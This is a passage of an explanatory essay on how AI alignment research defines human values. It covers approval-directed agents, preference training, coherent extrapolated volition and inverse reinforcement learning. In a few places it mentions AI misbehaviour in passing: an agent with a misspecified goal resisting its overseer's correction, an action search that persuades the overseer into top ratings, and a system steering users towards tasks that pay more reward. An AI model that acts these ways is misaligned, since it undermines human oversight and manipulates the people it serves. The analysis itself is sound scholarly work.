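A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whichever action best achieves some outcome. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur would make the moves most likely to win. An approval-directed Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would consider good, so he passes up a brilliant sacrifice if Hugh would think it a blunder even after long thought. Arthur plays somewhat worse as a result, but Christiano accepts this because Hugh then has to judge only the next action, not the whole future that a powerful agent might bring about. He also expects the design to fail less severely. If Hugh rates actions carelessly because he is apathetic, Arthur will work half-heartedly, and Hugh can notice and correct it, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to stop him from correcting it.

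*Abstract approval-direction*, an entry on the alignment website Arbital, considers an agent that wants to learn everything it can about its user and might think of taking the user's brain apart to read the information in it. A goal-directed agent would need a well-designed goal to rule this out, but an approval-directed agent only needs to make the easy prediction that the user would object.

An action counts as good if Hugh would approve of it, so nobody has to write down or infer his values, and Arthur doesn't have to represent them. Hugh may approve out of duty, religious conviction or taste, and the designer doesn't need to know which. His values still affect what happens, but only through his ratings.

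The ratings have to contain a lot of information, though, as one of Christiano's own examples shows. Arthur has to decide whether to drive over a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh could prevent this by rating the detour 0.995 and still giving 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses. The detour then has a higher expected rating than crossing, 0.995 compared with 0.99. So approval-direction spares the designer from specifying Hugh's trade-offs, but Hugh still has to express how bad a collapse is compared with a longer drive, which is the sort of information that a utility function contains.

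Critics have also pointed out that a powerful enough search through possible actions might find one whose description alone would persuade Hugh to give it a top rating. Christiano answers that the overseer should be more capable than whatever generates the actions. He suggests starting with weak agents and improving agent and overseer together, so his answer depends on whether the overseer can be kept ahead. He also worries that very long reflection could change Hugh's priorities in surprising ways, and prefers to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

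Preference training resembles this design but differs in two ways. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on the average comparison, far less than considered judgement takes. Their program also maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it could take a step that raters would dislike in order to earn more reward later. An approval-directed agent would not do this, because it rates each step separately. A chatbot trained to give single answers that raters will like is closer to Christiano's design, although its raters usually spend less time deliberating than Hugh would.

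### How common the theory is in alignment research

The survey by Smart and colleagues, published in August 2026, is the best attempt so far to count how many researchers rely on preferences in this way. It found that 82% of papers used preferences as a stand-in for values, only 9% based values on principles instead, and 91% didn't identify whose values they meant. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a picture of human nature from economics, in which values are individual, static and fit for maximising.

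Smart and colleagues' sample favoured this result because they drew it from papers that cite four works: the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, the InstructGPT paper, and two papers about training general-purpose assistants to be helpful and harmless. Of 576 such papers, they kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. They find it unsurprising that 87% of these papers use utility maximisation, since it is built into preference training. A sample of papers that cite Schwartz would have given a very different result.

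Some of the figures are also more reliable than others. The two annotators who read each paper agreed 85.5% of the time on whether it treats values as preferences or as principles, and 84.2% of the time on whether it uses utility maximisation. They agreed only 52.8% of the time on whether its account of values is thin (purely calculation) or thick (descriptive and set in a social context), and 51.0% of the time on whether it treats values as static or changing. Two people answering by coin toss would agree about half the time. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the figures in their table average about 70%. The findings about preferences and utility are therefore fairly reliable for this sample, but the findings that 66% of the papers give a thin account, 3% give a thick one and 53% treat values as static deserve very little weight.

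### Four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the whole approach preferentist, a word they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. They divide it into four theses and describe these as a cluster of views, so a researcher can accept one and reject another.

One claim about human behaviour is that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from this, and that some preferences are incomplete. For example, someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher income in one of the countries would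 settle the choice, and it may not. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

A utility function can't represent such a gap, because given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Preference training can also remove the gap from the data before anyone fits a function. Christiano and colleagues let people answer that they could not compare two clips, then left those pairs out of the data. This hardly matters for clips of a simulated robot, but in the choice between two countries it would discard the most important thing the person said.

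The next thesis is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. Its defenders often argue that anyone who does otherwise can be exploited. Suppose Ana has a nursing job and can't rank it against a career in music. She is willing to swap nursing for music, and later to swap music for a nursing job that pays slightly less than her old one. The two swaps she agreed to leave her worse off than when she started.

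Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that Ana can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the better-paid nursing job, so she refuses the worse-paid one. Her preferences remain incomplete, and nobody can exploit them in this way. If this is right, a capable AI system need not have a complete ranking of all outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the standard permits too much, since even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. They also argue that it doesn't help anyone judge which preferences are worth having.

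The two remaining theses concern the target of alignment. Preferentists hold that a system aligned with a single person satisfies her preferences as far as possible. But her preferences change, and some changes come from addiction or pressure. Should the system serve the preferences she has now or those she will have later? If it serves the later ones, it has an incentive to shape them so that they are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a system that collects reward across many tasks. If the system expects a reward of 0.9 whenever its user wants an email drafted and 0.4 whenever she wants a difficult program fixed, it can collect more reward by steering her towards emails.

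Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preference training doesn't follow this thesis, whatever its developers write. A contractor who compares two answers judges how well each follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than which would be better for her own life. They call this a judgement of "goodness-of-a-kind". On their reading, InstructGPT learned a rough standard for good assistants, and the comparisons were evidence about that standard. This seems to describe the contractors' task correctly, and it explains how their judgements could be useful to customers who want quite different things. It doesn't make the comparisons any more accurate, since a hurried judgement about what a good assistant would say may be as biased as one about what one wants.

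For many people, the last thesis holds that a system should satisfy their combined preferences. The usual argument comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Assume that every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that they share the same beliefs about the facts, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

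$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people obey the axioms, and doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's without a further moral argument. They also think that a single system that maximised the preferences of all humanity would require an impossible computation and concentrate far too much power.

Preference training combines people's judgements more crudely than Harsanyi's sum, which counts how strongly each person feels. Suppose 60% of raters find a joke mildly funny and 40% find it deeply insulting. Each rater contributes one comparison, so the reward model scores the answer with the joke $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, higher than the answer without it. A system that maximises reward will tell the joke every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that judgements about harm should sometimes give more weight to the people most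 affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. That may well be better, but it requires someone to decide who is most affected.

### The case for preferences

Developers still use preferences despite these objections, mainly because they can measure them. People can make a comparison in seconds without special training, and others can check the result. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over numerical scores partly because people found them easier to give in some domains. Ouyang and colleagues found that people who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred its answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original contractors did. Theories that define values as hidden states of the brain, or as the conclusions of an ideal process of reflection, do not yet have a comparable way to measure them.

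Preferences also seem to spare designers from deciding what counts as a value. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which frames alignment as building agents that act on their users' intentions, claims that its approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people supply enough feedback. There is a good moral reason to want this, since a few engineers shouldn't decide what is good for millions of users. If the system follows people's choices, the engineers don't have to claim that they know better. Anyone who objects that preferences are shallow should also explain who gets to overrule them.

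Designers still make more of these decisions than they seem to. The InstructGPT team selected contractors with a screening test and told them which qualities to look for. Other teams decide whether "I can't compare these" counts as an answer and how to combine raters who disagree. All of these decisions affect what the system will treat as good. The defence still partly holds, because designers can publish their instructions and change them, which is harder to do with assumptions hidden in a theory.

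Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. People buying apples are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a single scale does little harm there. An assistant that does Ana's shopping can therefore work quite well with a ranking of products. But if she asks whether to give up nursing for music, it could fit a reward function to all her past choices and give a confident answer even though she has no ranking of the two careers.

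## Values as what people would want if they knew and reflected more

People's choices reflect their mistakes as well as their values. A shopper who misreads a label appears to prefer the wrong jar, and a rater swayed by a confident tone may reward a false answer. One remedy is idealisation, which replaces what people want now with what they would want under better conditions, such as having more knowledge or more time to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal of this kind for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), usually shortened to CEV. He wanted a superintelligent AI to act on the wishes that humanity would share under those conditions.

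### From a decision to a volition

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he may take only one box. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. The example does not specify how to help. A friend could tell Fred about box B, let him look inside both, quietly move the diamond to box A, or let him lose so that he takes more care next time.

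Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) proposes to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were the kind of people they hope to be, and had matured further together. If Fred prefers a diamond to an empty box but is wrong about where the diamond is, an economist could handle the case without a new theory of values. CEV becomes distinctive only when more thought would change what Fred wants for its own sake.

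More knowledge would correct a mistake about what the boxes contain. Faster thinking would let people find solutions that they would otherwise have needed more time to reach. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate contraption of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week, and prefer it. Deliberating with others matters because people alone in padded cells would miss the influences that make them kinder.

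The wish to be a better person is the most contentious part. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

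This verdict depends on choosing Fred's hope over his hatred, though both are equally real and a scan of his brain would presumably show both. Yudkowsky sides with the hope because Fred would, but many people are less clear about which of their desires they endorse. Turchin and Denkenberger report that Luke Muehlhauser suggested a different filter. He distinguished a brain system that plans with a model of the world from one that repeats whatever worked before and one that resembles a reflex, and he suggested building CEV on the planning system alone. The two filters can disagree, since someone who visits his mother every Sunday out of habit may be glad that he has the habit.

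To extract a person's values, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would need a detailed model of their mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and not just a record of their choices. A program would use this model to estimate what the person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to write this program, and he expects that an AI would have to learn how to make these estimates.

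He suggests three measures of how far to trust a result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. Someone who wants a banana only as long as he hasn't got one is muddled. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree to it at once, while the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred might make no sense to him.

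### What "coherent" adds

The program would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, and the AI would act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky doesn't predict that they will agree about much. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes him as saying that the AI should keep options open where they don't. His later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. After any amount of reflection, nearly everyone would presumably still object to a machine that turned them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza topping. So the AI should stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings.

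In Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky wouldn't have the AI urge cheesecake on anyone, but he would have it protect the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation is too chaotic to yield an answer, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He gives no formula for combining the number of people who share a preference with its strength and clarity, and he calls his measures ad hoc.

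The first result is mainly meant to settle what should come next, which could be a better procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all, so it would not have to govern forever. This is also why Yudkowsky pools people's wishes instead of granting each person's separately. A collective process can later decide to leave everything to individuals, but if everyone starts with a separate wish, nobody can correct the rules for how the wishes interact.

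Yudkowsky called his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete within two days of writing it, because he had confused a procedure for getting started with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He decided that his rules about how much agreement an action needs belonged mostly to the description. He did not drop CEV itself, though some later writers have thought he did.

### Why not write the values down?

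Yudkowsky prefers extrapolation to a list of values because he thinks that any list a person could write would leave too much out. Alignment researchers call this claim the complexity of value. In the 2004 essay he imagines a person's values as a sum of many components:

$$U(x)=U_1(x)+U_2(x)+\dots+U_{245}(x)$$

Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that human values consist of 245 utility functions, $U_1$ to $U_{245}$, though he doesn't believe that human minds really run on utility functions. A designer who writes ten commandments for an AI captures at best rough versions of $U_1$ to $U_{10}$, and the AI disregards the other 235. If safety is on the list and liberty isn't, the AI may keep everybody safe by locking them up.

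He later added that value is fragile, so that a small error in specifying it can lose nearly everything. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat his comparison with a phone number, where one wrong digit connects you to a different person. But many descriptions of what people want get worse gradually as errors are introduced. A travel agent who doesn't know that you love music will probably book you a slightly duller holiday. The fragility claim is more plausible the harder a system optimises, because a powerful optimiser will sacrifice any amount of an unlisted good for a tiny gain in a listed one.

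Arbital also has an entry on the word "value", which Turchin and Denkenberger think Yudkowsky probably wrote. It defines value as the speaker's ultimate goal for the final outcome of Earth-originating intelligent life. The word is a placeholder, so that people who disagree about the goal can still discuss how to give it to a machine. One speaker may use it to mean a list of things people now enjoy, another may mean a single simple purpose, and Yudkowsky means what people would want after idealisation. Turchin and Denkenberger object that most people don't care about the remote future in their daily preferences, and that psychologists mean something else by the word. They are right about ordinary usage. Leila's and Tom's scores on Schwartz's questionnaire tell us almost nothing about what either of them wants for the galaxy in a million years, so psychologists will misunderstand a researcher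 who uses the word in both senses.

### Philosophical relatives

Philosophers had defended idealisation long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used a method he called reflective equilibrium to justify principles of justice. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles and revises either until they fit. If she believes that promises always bind, but also thinks that a doctor should break a lunch date to save a life, she has to revise one of the two. Yudkowsky later used Rawls's term for what people would want with perfect knowledge and self-control. Rawls's method is less demanding, because people carry it out themselves with the knowledge they have.

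*Full-information accounts* are closer to CEV. They hold that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him at age four might lose the aversion this way.

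Peter Railton's 1986 version uses the example of a traveller called Lonnie, who craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. Railton asks what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want, since the two selves can need different things. The informed Lonnie has no use for a guidebook, for example, but he would want the actual Lonnie to carry one.

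Brandt and Railton were concerned with the good of one person. Yudkowsky extended the approach to all of humanity, so CEV needs rules for disagreement. He also turned their criterion into a procedure for a machine to carry out. A criterion can be correct even if nobody can apply it, so Railton doesn't have to find out what an informed Lonnie would say about every hard choice. A machine has to produce an answer or detect that it has none, which is why CEV includes measures of spread, vetoes and a shutdown.

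In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky also claims less than the philosophers do. He writes that a CEV has no moral authority and that nobody has to change their mind because it disagrees with them. Arbital later pairs the proposal with a theory of ethics in which "right" means roughly what an idealised version of the speaker would want, but one can accept the proposal without the theory.

### The order of learning

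Full-information accounts assume that there is a fact about what a person would want after learning everything. Critics doubt this. They argue that learning changes a person's tastes and character, that earlier lessons affect how she responds to later ones, and that no order of learning is the correct one. If so, the same person may end up with different desires after learning the same facts in a different order.

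Suppose Ana can't rank nursing against music, but could spend a year on a hospital ward and a year with an orchestra before choosing. If the ward comes first, the friends she makes there may leave her impatient with musicians, and she chooses nursing. If the orchestra comes first, she chooses music, even though she has had the same two years' experience.

Yudkowsky's reply is that CEV treats such results as spread. If $E_\sigma(p)$ is the set of things that person $p$ would want after learning the facts in order $\sigma$, the AI should rely only on what every order has in common:

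$$\bigcap_{\sigma}E_\sigma(p)$$

This simplifies his proposal, which considers a range of probable outcomes instead of requiring the same result every time. The reply avoids arbitrary answers, but it leaves the AI with nothing to tell Ana about her career. The AI may still be confident that she doesn't want either employer to cheat her.

Somebody also has to decide which orders to include. A course of study designed by a cult would produce different wishes from one designed by a university, and the more courses the program includes, the less the resulting wishes will have in common. Yudkowsky wants people's own wishes about extrapolation to settle this. The program would begin with Fred's present idea of wisdom, ask what idea of wisdom a slightly wiser Fred would choose, and repeat. This avoids circularity, but different starting points might lead to different stable results. Yudkowsky accepts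 this, provided that each result is good enough to live with.

### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that full information may change someone so much that the informed self has no authority over the actual one. On her view, something can be good for a person only if it can matter to them. But a self who had taken in every fact and every possible experience might have a different personality and care about different things. So something isn't good for the actual person just because this informed self would want it.

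David Sobel had raised related problems a year earlier. To compare all the lives open to her, the informed self must know what each would be like from the inside, but some lives depend on not knowing the others. For example, someone who has sampled a thousand ways of life can't experience a life of unquestioned faith as the believer does. Sobel also worried that the informed self might find the actual self's life so limited that she would want it to end, as a person might rather die than live with severe brain damage.

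A reader's comment on the Arbital page suggests answering this last point by giving the ideal self only knowledge and skills that the actual person could have gained with enough time. The ideal self would then see the actual person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This probably helps with the death wish but does little about Rosati's objection, because even ordinary learning can make a person a stranger to her younger self.

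CEV's measure of distance is a better defence. The harder a wish is to explain to the present person, the less influence it has over what the AI does, although distant selves keep a strong power to veto. Those vetoes can also do harm. For example, a distant version of humanity that found religion embarrassing might forbid temples that millions of people now want. Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers is much stricter. He thinks a friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily accept, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He exempts the AI because people extrapolate unreliably and like to meddle. Justifying that exemption requires evidence that the AI is more reliable, which nobody has yet.

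### People who never agree

If people disagree only because some of them have the facts wrong, more knowledge should lead them to agree. But if they also differ in what they care about most, they may still disagree after learning more, and the wishes they share may be very few or unpleasant.

Yudkowsky expects more agreement than one might think, because many disputes rest on errors of fact or poor reasoning. He also argues that hatreds cancel out, since Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other pull in opposite directions, while the goodwill of people like Gandhi adds up. This is a guess about human nature, and it overlooks the obvious case in which a large majority despises a small minority and the majority's hatred adds up too.

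Yudkowsky admits elsewhere in the essay that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might agree on a rule that allows anyone to create conscious beings in a computer and torture them. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the procedure because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He replies to people who call humanity rotten that even this judgement relies on a standard that some human mind produced. That is true, but it doesn't follow that most people would adopt the standard if they reflected.

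Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue from humanity's moral record that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that discredit them. An extrapolated person would know this and might discard those values, but she would have to judge them by other values that evolution also helped to shape.

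Arbital's later version adds a safeguard. The program also extrapolates the project's contributors, and they vote yes or no on humanity's result. If they reject it, the program tries again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this too, the AI shuts down. The safeguard might stop the torturers, but it gives the contributors a special vote, even though the original essay said programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

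The rules for combining wishes can fail even when only a few people are malicious. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, proposed a parliament in which delegates bargain over decisions, and Arbital uses it as a model for CEV. If bargaining fails, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what this does when 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else. Say that a good future is worth 1 to the other 99%, an empty one 0, and hell −100. If they all want the same good future, a breakdown in the talks is worth

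$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01$$

to each of them. That is worse than an empty future, so the 1% can demand practically all the world's resources in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in 2023. He added that anyone who wouldn't reliably notice such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. A different fallback would avoid this particular result, but CEV needs some rule of this kind, and nobody has shown that a given rule is safe.

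It is also unclear whose values to count. Yudkowsky chooses everyone alive, partly because this is a simple boundary that rival groups could accept. Another comment on the Arbital page lists equally defensible alternatives, such as every creature whose values a program can extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or living people weighted by their present influence.

### Running and checking it

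To run CEV, a program would need accurate models of billions of minds and of how they affect each other. If the models were detailed enough, they might themselves be conscious, which would make running them a moral problem. Yudkowsky hopes that rough models would be enough, because the AI only has to find wishes that most people clearly share. Statistics about a population can be reliable even when predictions about individuals aren't.

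It is hard to check whether the outcome of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is right. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks build a CEV and are horrified that the future it recommends contains no glorious deaths in battle. Correcting this would impose their own values on everyone who comes later, but if they refused to look at the outcome, they would miss a programming error that was about to kill them all. Yudkowsky's compromise is a Last Judge, one broad-minded person who sees the outcome and may answer only yes or no. The judge would need to distinguish a shocking moral advance from an equally shocking mistake, and Yudkowsky doubts that he could do this himself.

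These difficulties explain why even CEV's inventor doesn't want it used for a first superintelligence. If artificial general intelligence is twenty years away or less, Arbital recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks and keeping CEV for a later one.

### How researchers regard it now

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, welcomed the fact that Yudkowsky no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that he discounted the politics that would come before a superintelligence. Defenders today make a political case for CEV, which they see mainly as something rival groups could agree on before anyone knows whom the result will favour. Arbital compares these groups to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experimental method. Unlike the physicists, who can each repeat a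 measurement, the rival groups would have to trust a computation that none of them can repeat.

The debate continued on LessWrong through 2025 and 2026. In January 2025, Cederborg published another criticism, "A problem shared by many different alignment targets". In April 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, published "Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad", which drew over a hundred comments. If he is right, it matters less whose wishes an AI extrapolates, and selfish majorities are much less of a worry. Other writers prefer to avoid far-reaching extrapolation. Roger Dearnaley proposed in December 2025 to rely on evolved moral intuitions instead, and Stuart Armstrong had earlier suggested synthesising a person's values from their existing preferences.

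Habryka's title applies the term CEV to a single man. According to the LessWrong entry, people often use it this way, to mean whatever an idealised version of a person would want, apart from any plan to build an AI. In this loose sense, the idea is already useful for small extrapolations. In Arbital's example, a friend asks you for orange juice when there is only lemonade in the fridge, and you bring him the lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew. An assistant can make the same kind of guess, and the friend can immediately tell it whether it guessed right, but he can't do that for a guess about what he would want after fifty more years of growing up.

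## Values as goals inferred from imperfect behaviour

If you ask for orange juice and there is none, someone who brings you lemonade instead has inferred a goal that your request didn't quite express. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to make such inferences by calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning uses someone's behaviour to infer the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. If the method worked well enough on people, an AI system could learn their values by watching them, without anyone having to write those values down.

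Suppose Nora walks to the station every morning. She can cross a lawn in three minutes or follow a path around it in five, and she takes the path. Let each minute of walking cost her 1 unit of reward, and let $c$ be what it costs her to walk on the lawn. If she is rational, the path must be at least as good for her as the lawn:

$$-5\ \ge\ -3-c$$

So $c$ is at least 2. When roadworks lengthen the path to nine minutes, she still takes it, so $c$ is at least 6. When they lengthen it to eleven, she crosses the lawn, so $c$ is at most 8. A program can use this estimate of $c$ to plan a route in a park Nora has never visited, where merely copying her would be useless, and it may find a better route than she would.

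But the estimate depends on Nora being rational and well informed. If she wrongly believes that the lawn is muddy, the estimate will reflect her dislike of mud even though there is none. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes how researchers have relaxed the assumption of rationality in stages. Since 2008, most have used the Boltzmann rule, as preference training does, but it handles repeated mistakes badly. Suppose Nora sets her alarm for six every evening and switches it off every morning. A program that expects only random errors will conclude that she wants both to set the alarm and to switch it off. Owain Evans and colleagues handled cases like this by inferring a person's preferences together with a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes soonest. This works if the researcher has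 thought of the right bias, which is difficult because psychologists have described hundreds.

### Sezener's simplest reward function

*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) proposes a general framework that doesn't need a list of biases. It equates a person's values with her reward function, which can be arbitrarily complex. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, the AI searches for two programs, one that computes the person's rewards and one that represents the person acting on them. Together they must reproduce everything she has done, and the AI favours the simplest combination that does. This preference for simplicity comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, which gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

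The blog post *Desiderata for a model of human values* tests Sezener's proposal against eight criteria and describes it as the only known attempt to model human values for AI safety engineering. Sezener gives an equation for the probability that a given program is the true source of a person's rewards. An AI could in principle use it to assess its model of that person's values. No computer can evaluate the equation exactly, but approximations may be possible.

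The proposal does worse on the other criteria. It is too general to test, and it treats the reward function as fixed, though people's values change. An addict who wants a drug, and also wants not to want it, has only one total reward in this model, so the model can't represent the conflict. The proposal also gives no way to extend old values to new situations. The blog post's example is American property law, which once gave landowners control over everything above their land. Aeroplanes made this absurd, and the law now stops ownership at a certain height. Landowners lost almost nothing they cared about, but finding that compromise requires knowing why they wanted control, and a reward function that fits their past behaviour needn't contain the reason.

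Turchin and Denkenberger add that some behaviour is unconscious or parasitic, and doubt that it should count as evidence of values. They also object that Sezener gets a "free lunch" by assuming that the person and her reward function are both simple. The phrase comes from Armstrong and Mindermann, whose result is the most serious obstacle to any such proposal.

### One policy, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer far more information than a real one could have. Their observer already knows the person's whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and only has to work out what she wants.

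They treat the policy as the product of two things. One is a reward function $R$. The other is a *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy, and which contains all of the person's intelligence, biases and confusion. A pair of planner and reward is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if it produces exactly that policy:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

Nora's choice between the path and the lawn has at least three such explanations. For simplicity, we can ignore the roadworks and suppose that she always takes the path.

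| Planner | Reward for path | Reward for lawn | What Nora does | What a robot that maximises her reward does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Takes the path | Keeps her on the path |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the path | Leads her across the lawn |
| Ignores reward: always picks the path | 0 | 0 | Takes the path | Has no reason to prefer either |

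The anti-rational Nora has the opposite reward function from the rational one, but she always picks the action it ranks worst, so she behaves in the same way. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, so watching her for another year won't help the robot choose between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's general theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. Their proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. This planner is compatible with any $R$, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results that no learning method beats the others without assumptions about the problem. They also see it as an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

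A cautious robot can't solve this problem by hedging. Suppose each option's reward may be anything from −1 to 1. The robot's *regret* is the most reward Nora could have had minus the reward she gets, so it can be at most 2. If the robot sends her along the path with probability $q$, its expected regret is $2q$ when the path is worth −1 and the lawn 1, and $2(1-q)$ when those rewards are swapped. Whatever $q$ is, one of these is at least 1, half of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues of the general result that, whatever a robot does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest possible.

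Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all of Nora's rewards, for example, changes neither what she would do nor which option is better for her, so this ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear when an observer sees a rational person act in enough different environments, as when the roadworks narrowed down $c$. But the ambiguity between planner and reward remains even after the observer has seen how the person acts in every environment.

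A program can still predict what people will do despite this ambiguity. A traffic planner who only wants to know how many people will walk past the lawn can use any row of the table. The ambiguity matters when a system takes the reward function out of the pair and tries to get Nora more reward than she would have got by herself. Doing better than Nora is the reason for learning a reward function instead of copying her.

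### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the anti-rational explanation, even though it looks absurd. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing being measured.

Start with any compatible pair. If you apply its planner to its reward function, you get the person's policy. So a description of the pair, plus one short instruction, is also a description of the policy, and no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The planner that ignores reward comes very close to this minimum, because its description is just the policy, a line that discards the input, and a reward function of zero. In symbols, for every compatible pair $(p,R)$,

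$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(p,R)+c$$

where $K$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, $p_\pi$ the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward, and $c$ here a small constant.

A second trivial pair explains the person's behaviour equally well. Its reward function gives 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for everything else, and its planner picks the highest immediate reward. On this explanation she never makes a mistake, so she must have wanted to miss the train and to misspell her own name on the form. An assistant that maximised this reward would help her do what she was already going to do.

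A realistic explanation has to reproduce the policy and separate the mistakes from the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the separation takes a lot of extra information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to contain the size of this effect for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Participants in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So the extra information doesn't seem to be in the policy, and it makes the realistic pair longer than the trivial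 ones.

Even if a designer found a way to exclude the trivial pairs, one could still take the realistic pair $(p,R)$, reverse the reward function, and use a planner that first reverses it back. The new pair $(-p,-R)$ produces the same policy and is only a few symbols longer. The designer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the programming language has short programs for simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. This is true of ordinary languages, but in a sufficiently strange one the single character "0" could stand for the correct planner and reward. To build that answer into the language, someone would already have to know it. The second and more important assumption is that the realistic pair has a longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann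 give reasons for this conjecture but no proof, and say that a formal definition of "realistic" would probably solve the whole problem. The minus-sign argument doesn't depend on this conjecture.

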